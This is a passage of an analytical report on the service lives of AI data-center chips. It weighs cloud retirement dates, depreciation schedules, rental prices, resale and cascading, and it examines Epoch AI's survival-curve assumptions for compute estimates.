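The best-dated retirements of AI chips come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which announces when it will withdraw a type of rented machine. Azure's first GPU machines, the first of which launched in 2016, used Nvidia's K80. Microsoft set August 31, 2023 as the retirement date for these machines and for those using the newer P100 and P40. It said it periodically retires old hardware because more powerful GPUs become available and to keep the service reliable. The K80 machines were still popular late in their life with students, developers and companies with light inference work, who cared more about a low hourly price than about speed.

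The P100 and P40 machines were in service for less time. Microsoft announced their availability on December 8, 2017, in *ND and NCv2 virtual machines now available*, so even the oldest had been in service for less than five years and nine months when Azure withdrew them.

Machines with the V100, the generation before the A100, lasted longer. Azure opened them to all customers on March 6, 2018, according to *NCv3 VMs generally available, other GPUs expanding regions* (EricStarker, 2018), a post by a Microsoft employee. Microsoft set their general retirement for September 30, 2025, more than seven and a half years later, and then extended the date in eight regions, to as late as June 2026. For one of these regions, China North 3, Microsoft's Chinese documentation gives June 2027 instead.

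That retirement covered only one series of Azure's V100 machines. In a migration guide updated in 2026, Microsoft still recommended another V100 series to customers leaving a product due to close in May 2027. Azure's A100 machines had no retirement date in September 2025, according to Shekhar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum.

#### The age of a model and the age of a chip

Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reproduces an estimate that Azure's K80, P100 and P40 GPUs served for seven to nine years. That estimate is measured from Nvidia's launch of the chips between 2014 and 2016, but Azure did not rent out a K80 until 2016 or a P100 until December 2017. Measured from the launch of Azure's own service, the K80 served for about seven years and the other two for less than six.

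Those are still maximum ages, because a cloud company keeps installing a model for years after it first appears. Suppose Azure had added V100s at a steady pace from March 2018 to March 2021. At the general retirement date, the oldest would have been about seven and a half years old and the newest four and a half, with an average of six, yet all of them would have left service on the same day. Survival curves assume that a chip's age determines when it leaves, but when a company closes a product line, the closing date matters more.

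A chip may remain in use after Azure stops offering it. Microsoft does not say whether it scrapped the withdrawn GPUs, sold them or moved them to internal work.

Service lives are easier to measure in supercomputers, because their owners usually install most of the chips at about the same time. Summit, which succeeded Titan at Oak Ridge, had more than 27,000 V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024, according to Goedecke, who found no sign that the laboratory had ever bought a second set. If it never did, most of those GPUs reached about six years. Titan ran for seven years, but because of the mass replacement, many of its GPUs were only two to four years old when it closed. Assigning all of them the machine's age would greatly overstate their service lives.

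#### Chips that are still running

Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, told the venture capital firm a16z that Google's "7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization". He also said that Google was limited by power, and that customers who would prefer the latest generation take whatever they can get. Under the replacement rule, a company short of power should be the first to remove such old chips. Google had kept them, which suggests that new TPUs were scarce too or did not suit the old sites.

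Vahdat's statement is good evidence that some old TPUs are still worth running, but it doesn't show how many Google has already retired. A company that had scrapped 90 percent of a cohort would still have 100 percent utilization if the remaining chips were fully booked. Vahdat may also have been giving the age of the TPU generations rather than of individual chips. Google introduced the second and third generations in 2017 and 2018, and it could have installed some of those chips well after that.

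Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, has never retired a working A100 server, according to its CEO, Matt Garman. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports his remarks from an interview on February 3 at Cisco's AI summit. Garman said that AWS had kept the servers because customers still wanted them, and that it had sold out of them completely. Cisco's listing of the interview, *Cloud & AI at Scale*, has no transcript, so the wording here comes from Fintool's article, which a software agent wrote.

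Garman said some of this demand comes from customers who run scientific simulations and need precise numbers. Newer chips gain speed on AI work partly by using less precise ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues' measurements support this. Performance on 64-bit numbers, the most precise format they studied, doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, and they conclude that Nvidia had given the circuits for it lower priority.

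Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the oldest at AWS in February 2026 were between five and six years old, and the newest may have been about two. Garman made an exception for failures, so his statement gives no information about how many A100s have broken.

The table lists the time since a model's launch separately from the maximum age any unit could have reached with that owner. Both figures keep rising while the chips are still running.

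| Chips and owner | In service from | Withdrawn | Years since the model's launch | Greatest possible age of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80, Azure | 2016 | August 2023 | 9 | About 7 |
| P100 and P40, Azure | December 2017 | August 2023 | 7 | 5.7 |
| V100, Azure (general date) | March 2018 | September 2025 | 8 | 7.6 |
| V100, Summit | 2018 | 2024 | 7 | About 6 |
| Old TPUs, Google | Not stated | Still running when Vahdat spoke | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |
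| A100, AWS | 2020 at the earliest | Still running in February 2026 | Over 5 | Over 5 |

Public announcements bias the evidence toward long service lives, because a company has to warn its customers before it closes a product line but can scrap a few racks without telling anyone. For example, according to an excerpt from its 2024 annual report reproduced by CapEdge, Amazon decided to retire certain servers and networking equipment early and took a charge of about $920 million in the fourth quarter. Deep Quarry (2025), a newsletter on company filings, adds that Amazon expected the decision to cost another $0.6 billion in 2025.

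The charge is mostly cost that Amazon had not yet depreciated, so the equipment originally cost more. If it was four years into a six-year schedule, with a third of its cost still on the books, $920 million would imply an original cost of nearly $2.8 billion. Amazon did not break down the charge by equipment type. If Garman was right about the A100s, they were not among the servers retired.

### What companies tell their accountants

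Large American companies publish the accounting useful lives of their servers. Data on actual retirement dates is rare, so people often use these figures instead.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for a subset | Subset cut from six to five in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Six years | Six years by 2023 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Six years | Six years by 2023 |
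| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from five in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | |
| Lambda | Five years | |
| Nebius | Four years | |

The figures for Microsoft, Alphabet and the last three companies, which are younger clouds that specialize in AI, come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). It also gives six years for Amazon, although Amazon had shortened the life of some equipment ten months earlier. SiliconANGLE expects the big clouds to settle on five years for AI hardware. It discloses that many of the companies it covers are its sponsors or clients.

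Amazon has changed its estimate of server life most often. It raised the estimate from three years to four in January 2020. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the later changes from company filings. In January 2022 Amazon raised the estimate to five years, citing better hardware, software and data center designs. The change cut that year's depreciation expense by $3.6 billion. The move to six years in January 2024 cut depreciation expense by another $3.2 billion.

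A year later Amazon partly reversed course with a cut to five years. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attributes the cut to faster technical progress, particularly in AI and machine learning. The shorter life added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Amazon's filing for that year, reproduced on the site EdgarTools, still lists servers and networking equipment at five to six years.

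In the same month, Meta instead raised the estimated life of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years after an assessment, and expected this to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which added $1.00 to after-tax profit per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Microsoft's most recent change, in July 2026, extended the accounting life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports. The change applies to buildings, though the headline alone could easily suggest that it applies to chips.

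#### Why these lives are not retirement records

An accounting life is a company's forecast of how long it will use an asset. When Amazon raised the accounting life of its servers from four years to five on January 1, 2022, it began to spread their remaining cost over a longer period, but the servers themselves did not change. If AWS depreciated its first A100s over five years, their book value had reached zero before Garman said they were sold out.

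Amazon's and Meta's forecasts also cover far more than AI chips, including network equipment and ordinary servers for websites and storage. The companies' opposite changes in January 2025 may partly reflect different mixes of equipment. They may also reflect different plans, since Amazon rents most of its computing to outside customers, who can leave for a rival with newer chips, while Meta uses its own.

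Depreciation expense is also a poor signal of removals. At AWS it rose 66 percent, from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later, according to Hudson Labs. A company buying hardware this fast will report rising depreciation even if it retires no machines.

Owners start depreciating equipment only when it enters service, and much of it is bought well before then. At the end of 2025 Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $50.6 billion a year before, according to figures in its annual report reproduced by EdgarTools (2026). These would include unfinished buildings as well as servers, so the total is a poor guide to the number of idle chips. But an estimator who counts six years from the date of sale will still remove chips from the stock too early.

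Accounting lives are some evidence of when servers are retired, because auditors review them and the companies know more than any outsider about when their own servers leave. Amazon shortened its accounting life even though doing so lowered its reported profits, so the change probably reflects a real change in plans for some of its equipment. Five to six years is a reasonable estimate of the big owners' own central guess, but accounting lives don't show how retirements spread around it.

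### The dispute over two to three years

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, accused the big technology companies of stretching their depreciation schedules to inflate profits. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reports that Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, both consider schedules of two or three years realistic. Nvidia responded with a public statement defending schedules of four to six years.

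The choice of depreciation schedule matters a lot to investors. In an illustration by Kshirsagar, Microsoft buys $40 billion of computing hardware in a year. Depreciation on that purchase is about $13 billion a year over three years, or about half that over six. If Microsoft bought the same amount every year, the difference in annual depreciation between the two schedules would widen to $20 billion in the third year and disappear by the sixth, when annual depreciation would be $40 billion under either. If purchases kept growing, the difference would persist. The schedule does not affect the number of chips in service, which depends only on whether owners actually retire the chips after three years.

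#### The Google architect's estimate

Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses have converged on one to three years, but describes only one of them, an assessment by an unnamed Google architect. According to the architect, heat and electrical stress wear out GPUs that are busy 60 to 70 percent of the time in one or two years, or three at most.

Goedecke traced the estimate to a screenshot of an interview, which an anonymous investor called Tech Fund had posted on Twitter and the news site Tom's Hardware had then reported. Goedecke thinks the interview came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. The architect probably did work at Google, since Tegus would have wanted proof, but insiders are rewarded for sounding confident in such interviews. The answer reads as a guess. After a year or two of constant heavy use, the architect says, "I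 think the lifespan will be three years at most". People later retold this as a typical life of one to two years, with three as the exception.

The evidence also contradicts a three-year limit. If it held for GPUs in general, nearly every A100 sold before 2023 would have failed by the start of 2026, but AWS was still renting out its A100s then and had no more available. Nearly all of Titan's best-cooled GPUs also lasted more than three years. Newer chips draw more power than the A100, but nobody has published records of a modern AI cluster wearing out as quickly as the architect said.

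AFP's article also cites a 9 percent annual failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training run, but that figure counts interruptions, most of them temporary. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, says there that AI chips run so hot that some burn out, which surely happens, but he gives no rate.

#### The case from obsolescence

Kshirsagar argues more convincingly that a three-year-old chip can become obsolete while it still works if rivals have much faster hardware. Nvidia has shortened the time between generations. Less than a year after launching Blackwell, it announced a successor, Rubin, with 7.5 times the performance, though AFP does not say which systems or number formats the comparison uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that comparing across number formats can nearly double the apparent rate of progress.

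Critics can cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that once Blackwell was available, there were "not many" circumstances in which the previous generation, Hopper, would do. Huang was selling Blackwell at the time. A customer choosing between the two has to pay for either chip, while the owner of an H100, a Hopper chip, has already paid for it and compares its earnings with its running costs. Owners could therefore keep running their H100s even if nobody wanted to buy new ones.

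Luria also expects chips to lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three or four years. Even if that is right, a chip that has lost most of its resale value can still earn several times the price of its electricity. Kshirsagar also cites Barclays, which cut its earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10 percent to allow for more realistic depreciation. Those forecasts rest on an assumption about service lives, so they can't be evidence for it.

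#### The case for four to six years

According to AFP, Nvidia based its defense on real-world evidence and usage trends. Nvidia has an interest in long service lives, because customers who expected their chips to last only two years would buy fewer and find it harder to borrow. Several of the specialist clouds have used their chips as collateral for loans.

Alpine Macro, an investment research firm whose note Ma summarizes, gives three reasons to expect longer lives. The first is that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. This helps an A100 cover its running costs, but newer chips benefit from better software too, so it may do little to keep an A100 in use where power is scarce. The second is growing demand for inference, which often doesn't need the latest hardware. Alpine Macro supports this with Google's old TPUs, so its note and Vahdat's interview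 count as one piece of evidence. The third is demand from China, which would keep chips in the world's stock after their American owners no longer wanted them.

Some of the evidence for longer lives is no better than the architect's guess. Goedecke cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who said their university cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. The commenter gives no records, and a university may use its GPUs less heavily than a cloud company does.

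The dated retirements are more persuasive. Azure kept its first three GPU product lines for between five and a half and eight years, and AWS had not deliberately retired any A100s by the time its oldest were more than five years old. A service life of two to three years does not fit this record. Four to six years fits better, though it may be too short for the V100. Burry and Kshirsagar could still be right that a chip spends only two or three years on the most demanding and best-paid work, which would seriously affect profits.

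No large owner has yet had to decide whether to keep or retire a whole fleet of six-year-old H100s, so the record lacks its most important case. Azure bought its K80s and V100s before the surge in AI spending, when GPUs were a small part of a data center and a site was less likely to run out of power. H100s, which now make up much of the older stock, draw 700 watts each and occupy sites that owners would like to fill with newer chips.

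A collapse in demand for AI would not necessarily make owners retire their chips sooner. Goedecke expects owners short of money to keep running the chips they have, and the thresholds worked out above support this. If an H100's earnings fell from $2 an hour to 50 cents, they would still be more than four times its electricity cost, and replacing it with a B200 would no longer pay. Owners are more likely to retire working H100s early if demand stays high, power stays scarce and new chips become easy to buy.

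## Older chips moved to inference or resold

Chips no longer used in the newest clusters usually move to less demanding work, a process known as cascading, and still count as part of the installed stock.

### How the cascade works

Cascading starts with frontier training, the training of the most capable models. Thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results at every step, so the slowest chips limit the speed of the whole run. Developers want many identical, recent chips for this, with fast links between them. When a new generation arrives, they can use the old cluster for smaller training runs, such as experiments or fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task.

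Next, the chips can serve models to users. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, but a small model can do that on an old chip. Once a chip is too slow for this, it can still do batch work, such as sorting a million documents overnight, where the total cost matters far more than the time each document takes. Finally, the owner can sell the chip, at home or abroad, or scrap it.

The investment newsletter post *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (MBI Deep Dives, 2025) quotes a schedule in which an A100 bought for training in 2021 moves to fast inference in 2024 and to bulk inference by 2026, extending its useful life from two years to six or seven. The schedule is an analyst's model of what owners could do and isn't based on tracking actual A100s.

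Chips can skip stages or go through them in another order. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, H100s can still offer the best value for training, while inference with large "mixture of experts" models runs best on Nvidia's newest systems. These models use only some of their parameters for each word but must keep all of them in memory, and the new systems link 72 GPUs closely enough to share one model. An owner might therefore keep training on H100s and serve users from newer Blackwell chips.

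### What an old chip can still do

A chip's memory, bandwidth, number formats and energy use decide which work it can take on. Memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold. Bandwidth, the rate at which it reads that memory, limits how fast it can answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the chip normally has to read through the whole model once. For a single user, therefore,

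tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

The table applies this to a model with 20 billion parameters at one byte each, or 20 gigabytes. The other figures are Nvidia's specifications for the common server versions.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Smallest fast floating-point format | Power | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB | 16-bit | 300 W | 45 |
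| A100 (larger version) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB | 16-bit | 400 W | 100 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 8-bit | 700 W | 168 |
| B200 | About 180 GB | 8 TB | 4-bit | 1,000 W | 400 |

The smaller V100 can't hold this model. The A100 can, and it generates text faster than anyone reads, though a programmer waiting for thousands of lines of code would notice that it is slower than a B200. In batch work, one pass through the model can serve many requests at once. With 50 requests at a time, the A100 could in principle produce 5,000 tokens a second.

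Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and less computation. The A100 can compute quickly with 8-bit whole numbers but not with the 8-bit floating-point numbers that many newer models use. Software can convert these to 16-bit numbers, but the chip's peak speed is then half what it is with 8-bit whole numbers. The V100 also lacks BF16, the 16-bit format that developers now usually use to train models.

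An old chip's energy use determines which sites can run it, but not which workloads it can handle. A site with spare power can keep A100s for batch work, and so can an older building that can't cool a rack of Blackwell chips.

### What each move does to the count

Most of these moves leave the world's installed stock unchanged, although they may alter the totals for a company or a country:

| Move | Companies' totals | Countries' totals | World total |
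|---|---|---|---|
| From training to inference in the same company | No change | No change | No change |
| Rented to a foreign customer, chip stays put | No change in ownership | No change in location | No change |
| Sold within the country | Seller's falls, buyer's rises | No change | No change |
| Sold abroad | Seller's falls, buyer's rises | One falls, the other rises | No change |
| Stored for later use | No change | No change | No change, but fewer chips in use |
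| Scrapped | Owner's falls | Falls | Falls |

A chip can be owned by a company in one country, used by a company from another and located in a third. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reports that China's Tencent is renting 100,000 AI chips from the American company Oracle in data centers in Southeast Asia. The reported price of about $7 billion over five years works out to about $1.60 per chip-hour. That looks low compared with current H100 rents, but neither company has disclosed which chips the deal covers.

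Resale causes double counting when an estimator adds up clusters instead of Nvidia's sales. Suppose a cloud company announces a cluster of 50,000 A100s in 2023. Three years later it sells 20,000 of them to a startup, which announces a 20,000-GPU cluster. Adding the two announcements gives 70,000 GPUs, although there are only 50,000. A total based on Nvidia's revenue avoids this error, because Nvidia earns nothing from the second sale. An estimator who works from clusters has to count every owner's chips as of the same date, or subtract resold chips from the seller's total when adding them to the buyer's.

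The worldwide error is small while the stock of chips is growing quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that it is below a twelfth. The error could be much larger for a country or group of companies that buys mostly used chips.

Renting can also cause chips to be counted more than once, even if none are sold. SemiAnalysis describes large cloud companies that rent capacity from smaller ones and pass it on to AI developers, and it has heard of tenants who sublet parts of their clusters. If the owner, the tenant and the subtenant all mention the same chips in public, a list compiled without checking for overlap will count them three times.

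A chip in a warehouse or shipping container is neither in use nor retired. If owners resold 200,000 chips a year and each chip spent three months between data centers, 50,000 would be out of use at any time. If a chip never finds a buyer, its service life ended when its first owner unplugged it.

### Rents for older chips in 2026

Owners have little reason to scrap chips that customers still want to rent. Several firms publish rental prices, but each measures something slightly different. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about one-year H100 contracts. Mihir Kshirsagar's post for Princeton CITP, *AI Chip Lifespans*, quotes rates from the data firm Silicon Data. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives prices from the trading platform Ornn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)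 compares an index of completed rentals with the median of 36 advertised rates.

| Date | Measure | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 |
| December 17, 2025 | Silicon Data | $2.10 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn | $2.69 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| October 16, 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | Advertised rates | $3.53 |

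Price changes are reliable only when measured within one series. The completed-rentals index rose 4.6 percent in the 30 days to mid-October, which puts it at about $2.62 in mid-September, shortly after Ornn had reported $3.28. That gap more likely reflects a difference in method than a sudden crash. Both series that cover more than a month or so rose. One-year contracts gained 38 percent in five months, and the completed-rentals index was higher in October than in September. Even so, H100 rental prices remain far below their early peak of more than $8 an hour.

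Short-term rent for the newer B200 was 28 percent higher in November 2026 than in May, a much larger rise than for the H100 or A100, according to Silicon Data figures reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. At Ornn's September prices, a B200 earned $6.75 an hour and about 44 percent more per kilowatt than an H100. An owner short of power would have had good reason to replace H100s with B200s if it could get them.

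Short-term prices also overstate what most chips earn. In *Adding It Up*, an analysis of data center contracts, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that CoreWeave's three- to six-month deals brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $9.7 to $18.7 million for five-year contracts in the industry. SemiAnalysis says that customers rent most GPUs for at least six months, so its contract series is the better guide to an owner's income. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange such rentals, which gives it some interest in an active market.

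#### Why a falling rent does not mean fewer chips

The median advertised rent for "legacy" GPUs, those from before 2020, fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026 (Sarı, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*). Cloud providers were still offering these chips at the lower price, and an owner who can cover electricity and upkeep at that rate has no need to retire a chip. If owners had scrapped their old GPUs in large numbers, the shortage might have pushed rents up.

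GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks rental listings, showed V100s from 5.3 cents an hour in September 2026. If a V100 and its supporting equipment draw 600 watts, the electricity costs about 5 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners were therefore still offering the cheapest V100s at close to the price where switching them off would save money.

The median price can also change when different companies advertise. In October 2024 the legacy group had a higher median than GPUs from 2020 to 2023, probably more because of which companies listed them than because of their performance. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average for the H100, A100 and B200 that is designed to resist such jumps.

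A drop in listings is just as ambiguous. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers have been renewing their contracts for H100 clusters, so those chips do not return to the open market. An analyst who relied only on listings could mistake them for retired chips even though they are running at full load.

### Contract renewals and resale

Renewals are stronger evidence than advertised prices, because a customer has agreed to pay for an old chip for years ahead. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, with some renewals running into 2028. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in 2025 that a new customer had immediately taken a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price. In August 2026 he disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs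 from 2020 can generate profit*.

The nine years in the headline are measured from the A100's launch. Nvidia made the chip until 2024, so the GPUs in the contract could be only five years old when the contract ends. It is still good evidence that someone expects A100s to be worth renting in 2029.

CoreWeave has an incentive to publicize its best renewals. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) notes that doubts about how long its GPUs will last have put off some investors, and the company carries $46.7 billion of property on its books. According to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026), Intrator expects more than 130,000 GPUs to come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 more in 2028. He says customers are competing for them. The share of these GPUs that finds new contracts,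 and at what price, will be much more informative than one batch at 95 percent.

Good evidence on resale is harder to find. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that owners rarely dismantle or move an installed rack, because the powered and cooled space around it is scarcer than the chips. Used cards do trade separately, but none of the companies it follows values its equipment at those prices. The loan agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, also forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. These companies are much more likely to rent an old chip to a new customer than to sell it.

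China is the most likely destination for chips that do move. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the black-market price of restricted Nvidia chips there more than doubled in the first half of 2026. At such prices, exporting a used H100 would be worthwhile, but the increase doesn't show how many chips are sold, and many may be new ones that smugglers diverted in transit from the factory.

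### Is the resale market too thin?

When critics questioned the depreciation schedules of Nvidia's customers, the company pointed to the secondary market, where buyers use older chips for inference and scientific computing. Kshirsagar replied in December 2025 that this market would justify five- or six-year schedules only if three conditions held, and that none did.

First, there must be enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center hardware a year, and the market for old chips was much smaller. Most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own GPUs, so few need a used one. Running a used GPU also requires power, cooling and skilled staff, and most companies that have all three have old GPUs of their own to sell.

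New chips must also not arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compares AI chips with Tesla's cars, whose used prices fell by 25 to 30 percent a year after the company cut the price of new ones. Nvidia has not cut its prices, but releasing a new generation every 12 to 18 months has a similar effect, because each dollar buys more computing.

In December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that both rents had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin, so owners were charging almost nothing for the hardware itself. Rents should be higher if older chips remain valuable for inference or resale.

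The argument about rents is the weakest. At $1.35 an hour, an A100 in constant use brings in about $11,800 a year, roughly what it cost to buy in 2022. Electricity costs 6.4 cents an hour, and staff, buildings and networks probably don't use up nearly all of the rest. An A100 also rented for 64 percent as much as an H100 while doing about 32 percent as many operations. That is a smaller gap in rents than Kshirsagar expected, and it suggests strong demand for the older chip. H100 rents have since risen.

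The shortage of 2026 also meets the second condition, at least for now, because old chips did not have to compete with a large supply of new ones. SemiAnalysis reported that by March customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Memory prices had risen so steeply that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

Rihard Jarc, an analyst whom MBI Deep Dives quotes and disagrees with, argues that two customers have driven up demand by selling AI services below cost, which they can do only as long as investors cover the losses. If Jarc is right, rents in 2026 are poor evidence of what rents will be in 2029.

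Kshirsagar's point about buyers will also matter more with time. If the capacity sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips that are now three years old amount to about a sixteenth of what Nvidia and its rivals are now selling, so the $115 billion comparison overstates how much buyers have to absorb. In 2029, though, the chips turning three will be those sold in 2026, which will outnumber the chips from all earlier years combined.

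A shortage of buildings with power would reduce the installed stock more surely than a fall in resale prices. Kshirsagar accepts that old chips will find buyers, though only at low prices. But if an owner has to switch off an H100 to free power for a B200, and no other site has room for the H100, it goes into storage or to a recycler.

### Should an old chip count in full?

H100-equivalents make no allowance for age, so an A100 always counts as about 0.32. Discounting old chips for their limits would bring the total closer to what national accountants call a productive stock. The right discount depends on the work:

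| Basis of comparison | Weight of one A100, with the H100 at 1 |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | 0.32 |
| Model in 8-bit floating point, converted to 16-bit | 0.16 |
| Memory bandwidth (80 GB version) | 0.60 |
| Rent in December 2025 | 0.64 |

The 147,645 A100s that Nvidia sold in early 2022 count as 46,554 H100-equivalents by peak operations. They count as about 23,300 for models that need a number format the A100 lacks, and as nearly 89,000 when they answer one user at a time, because bandwidth is then the limit. A general discount for age would make the last estimate less accurate. Old chips handle very large models less well than you would expect from either task-specific figure, because these models run across many chips and depend on the links between them.

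Utilization can mean two things, and only one of them justifies a discount. A GPU that stands idle because nobody has booked it could start work tomorrow, so its capacity is intact. A GPU that is busy but reaches only part of its peak speed does provide less. New chips fall short of their peak as well, however. Meta's H100s reached about 40 percent of theirs when they trained Llama 3. Since an H100-equivalent compares chips with the H100, only the difference between the two should count:

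discounted capacity = peak capacity × (old chip's share of peak / H100's share of peak) × (old chip's uptime / H100's uptime)

If the A100s reached only half the H100's share of peak performance because of the missing format, and spent three more weeks a year under repair, the 46,554 H100-equivalents would shrink to about 21,900. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the format, since the repairs alone would lower the total by only 6 percent. Both inputs are guesses. There is also little evidence on whether older chips sit idle more often, and on the Delta system in Illinois, the A100s were busier than the newer H100s.

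An estimator who discounts for downtime must also check that the survival curve has not already removed the chips under repair. It is safer to publish the peak total first and the discounted total beside it, because readers interested in different workloads will want different discounts. Halving the weight of older chips that make up 5 percent of capacity lowers the world total by only 2.5 percent, but it halves the estimate for a university whose whole cluster consists of A100s.

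## What published estimates of AI compute assume about retirement

Published totals of AI computing power rarely exclude retired chips. Epoch AI subtracted them in a February 2025 estimate of Nvidia's computing power, but not in the sales dataset it launched in January 2026. Its newer datasets on who owns and who uses the chips mostly don't subtract them either.

### Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of Nvidia computing power

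Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each generation of Nvidia's data center GPUs provided. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter but not how many of each chip it sold, so Epoch AI took the mix of chips from its dataset of AI clusters, which lists the GPUs at each known site. The dataset covers only about a fifth of what customers spent, so Epoch AI used Nvidia's revenue to set the scale of the estimate.

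Suppose Nvidia's data center revenue in some quarter was $10 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of this, or $8 billion, paid for chips and the rest for networking equipment. To allow for installation time, it matches the revenue to GPUs that entered service three months later. If the known clusters added GPUs worth $1.6 billion, it multiplies the count of each GPU model by five, assuming the unknown clusters have the same mix. It then multiplies each count by that model's peak speed to get the capacity added that quarter, and adds up the quarters to get a cumulative total.

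Epoch AI prices GPUs by starting from the launch price and lowering it by 30 percent a year. It uses this price to convert Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips. Rates between 10 and 40 percent a year gave totals from 3 to 5 million H100-equivalents, a wider range than varying the average lifespan from three to nine years gave. Epoch AI calls the price decline depreciation, but it is unrelated to the adjustment for failed chips, which Epoch AI also calls "depreciated".

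The central estimate for the end of 2024, after subtracting failed chips, was 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second at 16-bit precision, with a 90 percent interval from 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so the total is equivalent to roughly 4 million H100s. It had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The estimate excludes gaming GPUs and other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs.

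### A bell curve around five years

Epoch AI assumes that GPU lifespans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5. The share of a cohort that survives to age a is then

S(a) = 1 − Φ((a − 5) / 1.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this curve with a constant hazard that has the same five-year mean.

| Age in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
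|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving, Epoch AI's normal curve | 99.6% | 98% | 91% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| Surviving, constant hazard | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% | 37% | 30% | 20% |

On Epoch AI's curve, owners lose almost no GPUs in their first two years. The loss rate then rises, and a third of the GPUs that reach age four are lost by age five.

Epoch AI took the standard deviation from the research group AI Impacts. It based the mean on two failure figures, 2.9 years from Titan and about nine years from the Llama 3 training run. It rounded these to three and nine years and took their geometric mean, √(3 × 9), which is about 5.2 years. The arithmetic mean would have been six years.

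Epoch AI describes both figures as lower bounds on lifespan. If they were, a value between them would be too low for at least one of the two chips. For example, an average lifespan of five years would be too low for the H100 if its lower bound is nine.

The bell shape does not follow from these figures either. Using a mean time between failures as an average life assumes a constant hazard, so survival would follow the constant-hazard row of the table, with heavy losses from the start. The Llama 3 rate, taken at face value, would remove about a tenth of new H100s in their first year, while Epoch AI's curve removes 0.4 percent. The curve's early losses are close to the replacement rates at Delta, the Illinois system, which were under 1 percent a year.

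Epoch AI describes the whole step as a deduction for hardware failures, so the curve doesn't account for owners who switch off working chips. The cluster data include some of those decisions. When Epoch AI learns that an operator has replaced a cluster's GPUs with newer ones, it removes the old GPUs from that date. This misses replacements that don't become public, and the removed GPUs may still be running somewhere else.

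The argument for a five-year service life is weaker than the estimate itself, if the estimate covers all causes together. Five years is at the low end of the five to six years over which most big owners depreciate their servers, but it may still be too short. The curve removes a quarter of a cohort by age four and half by age five. Yet AWS was still keeping all its working A100 servers when the oldest had passed five years, so failures alone would have had to run at many times Delta's rate to remove half of them.

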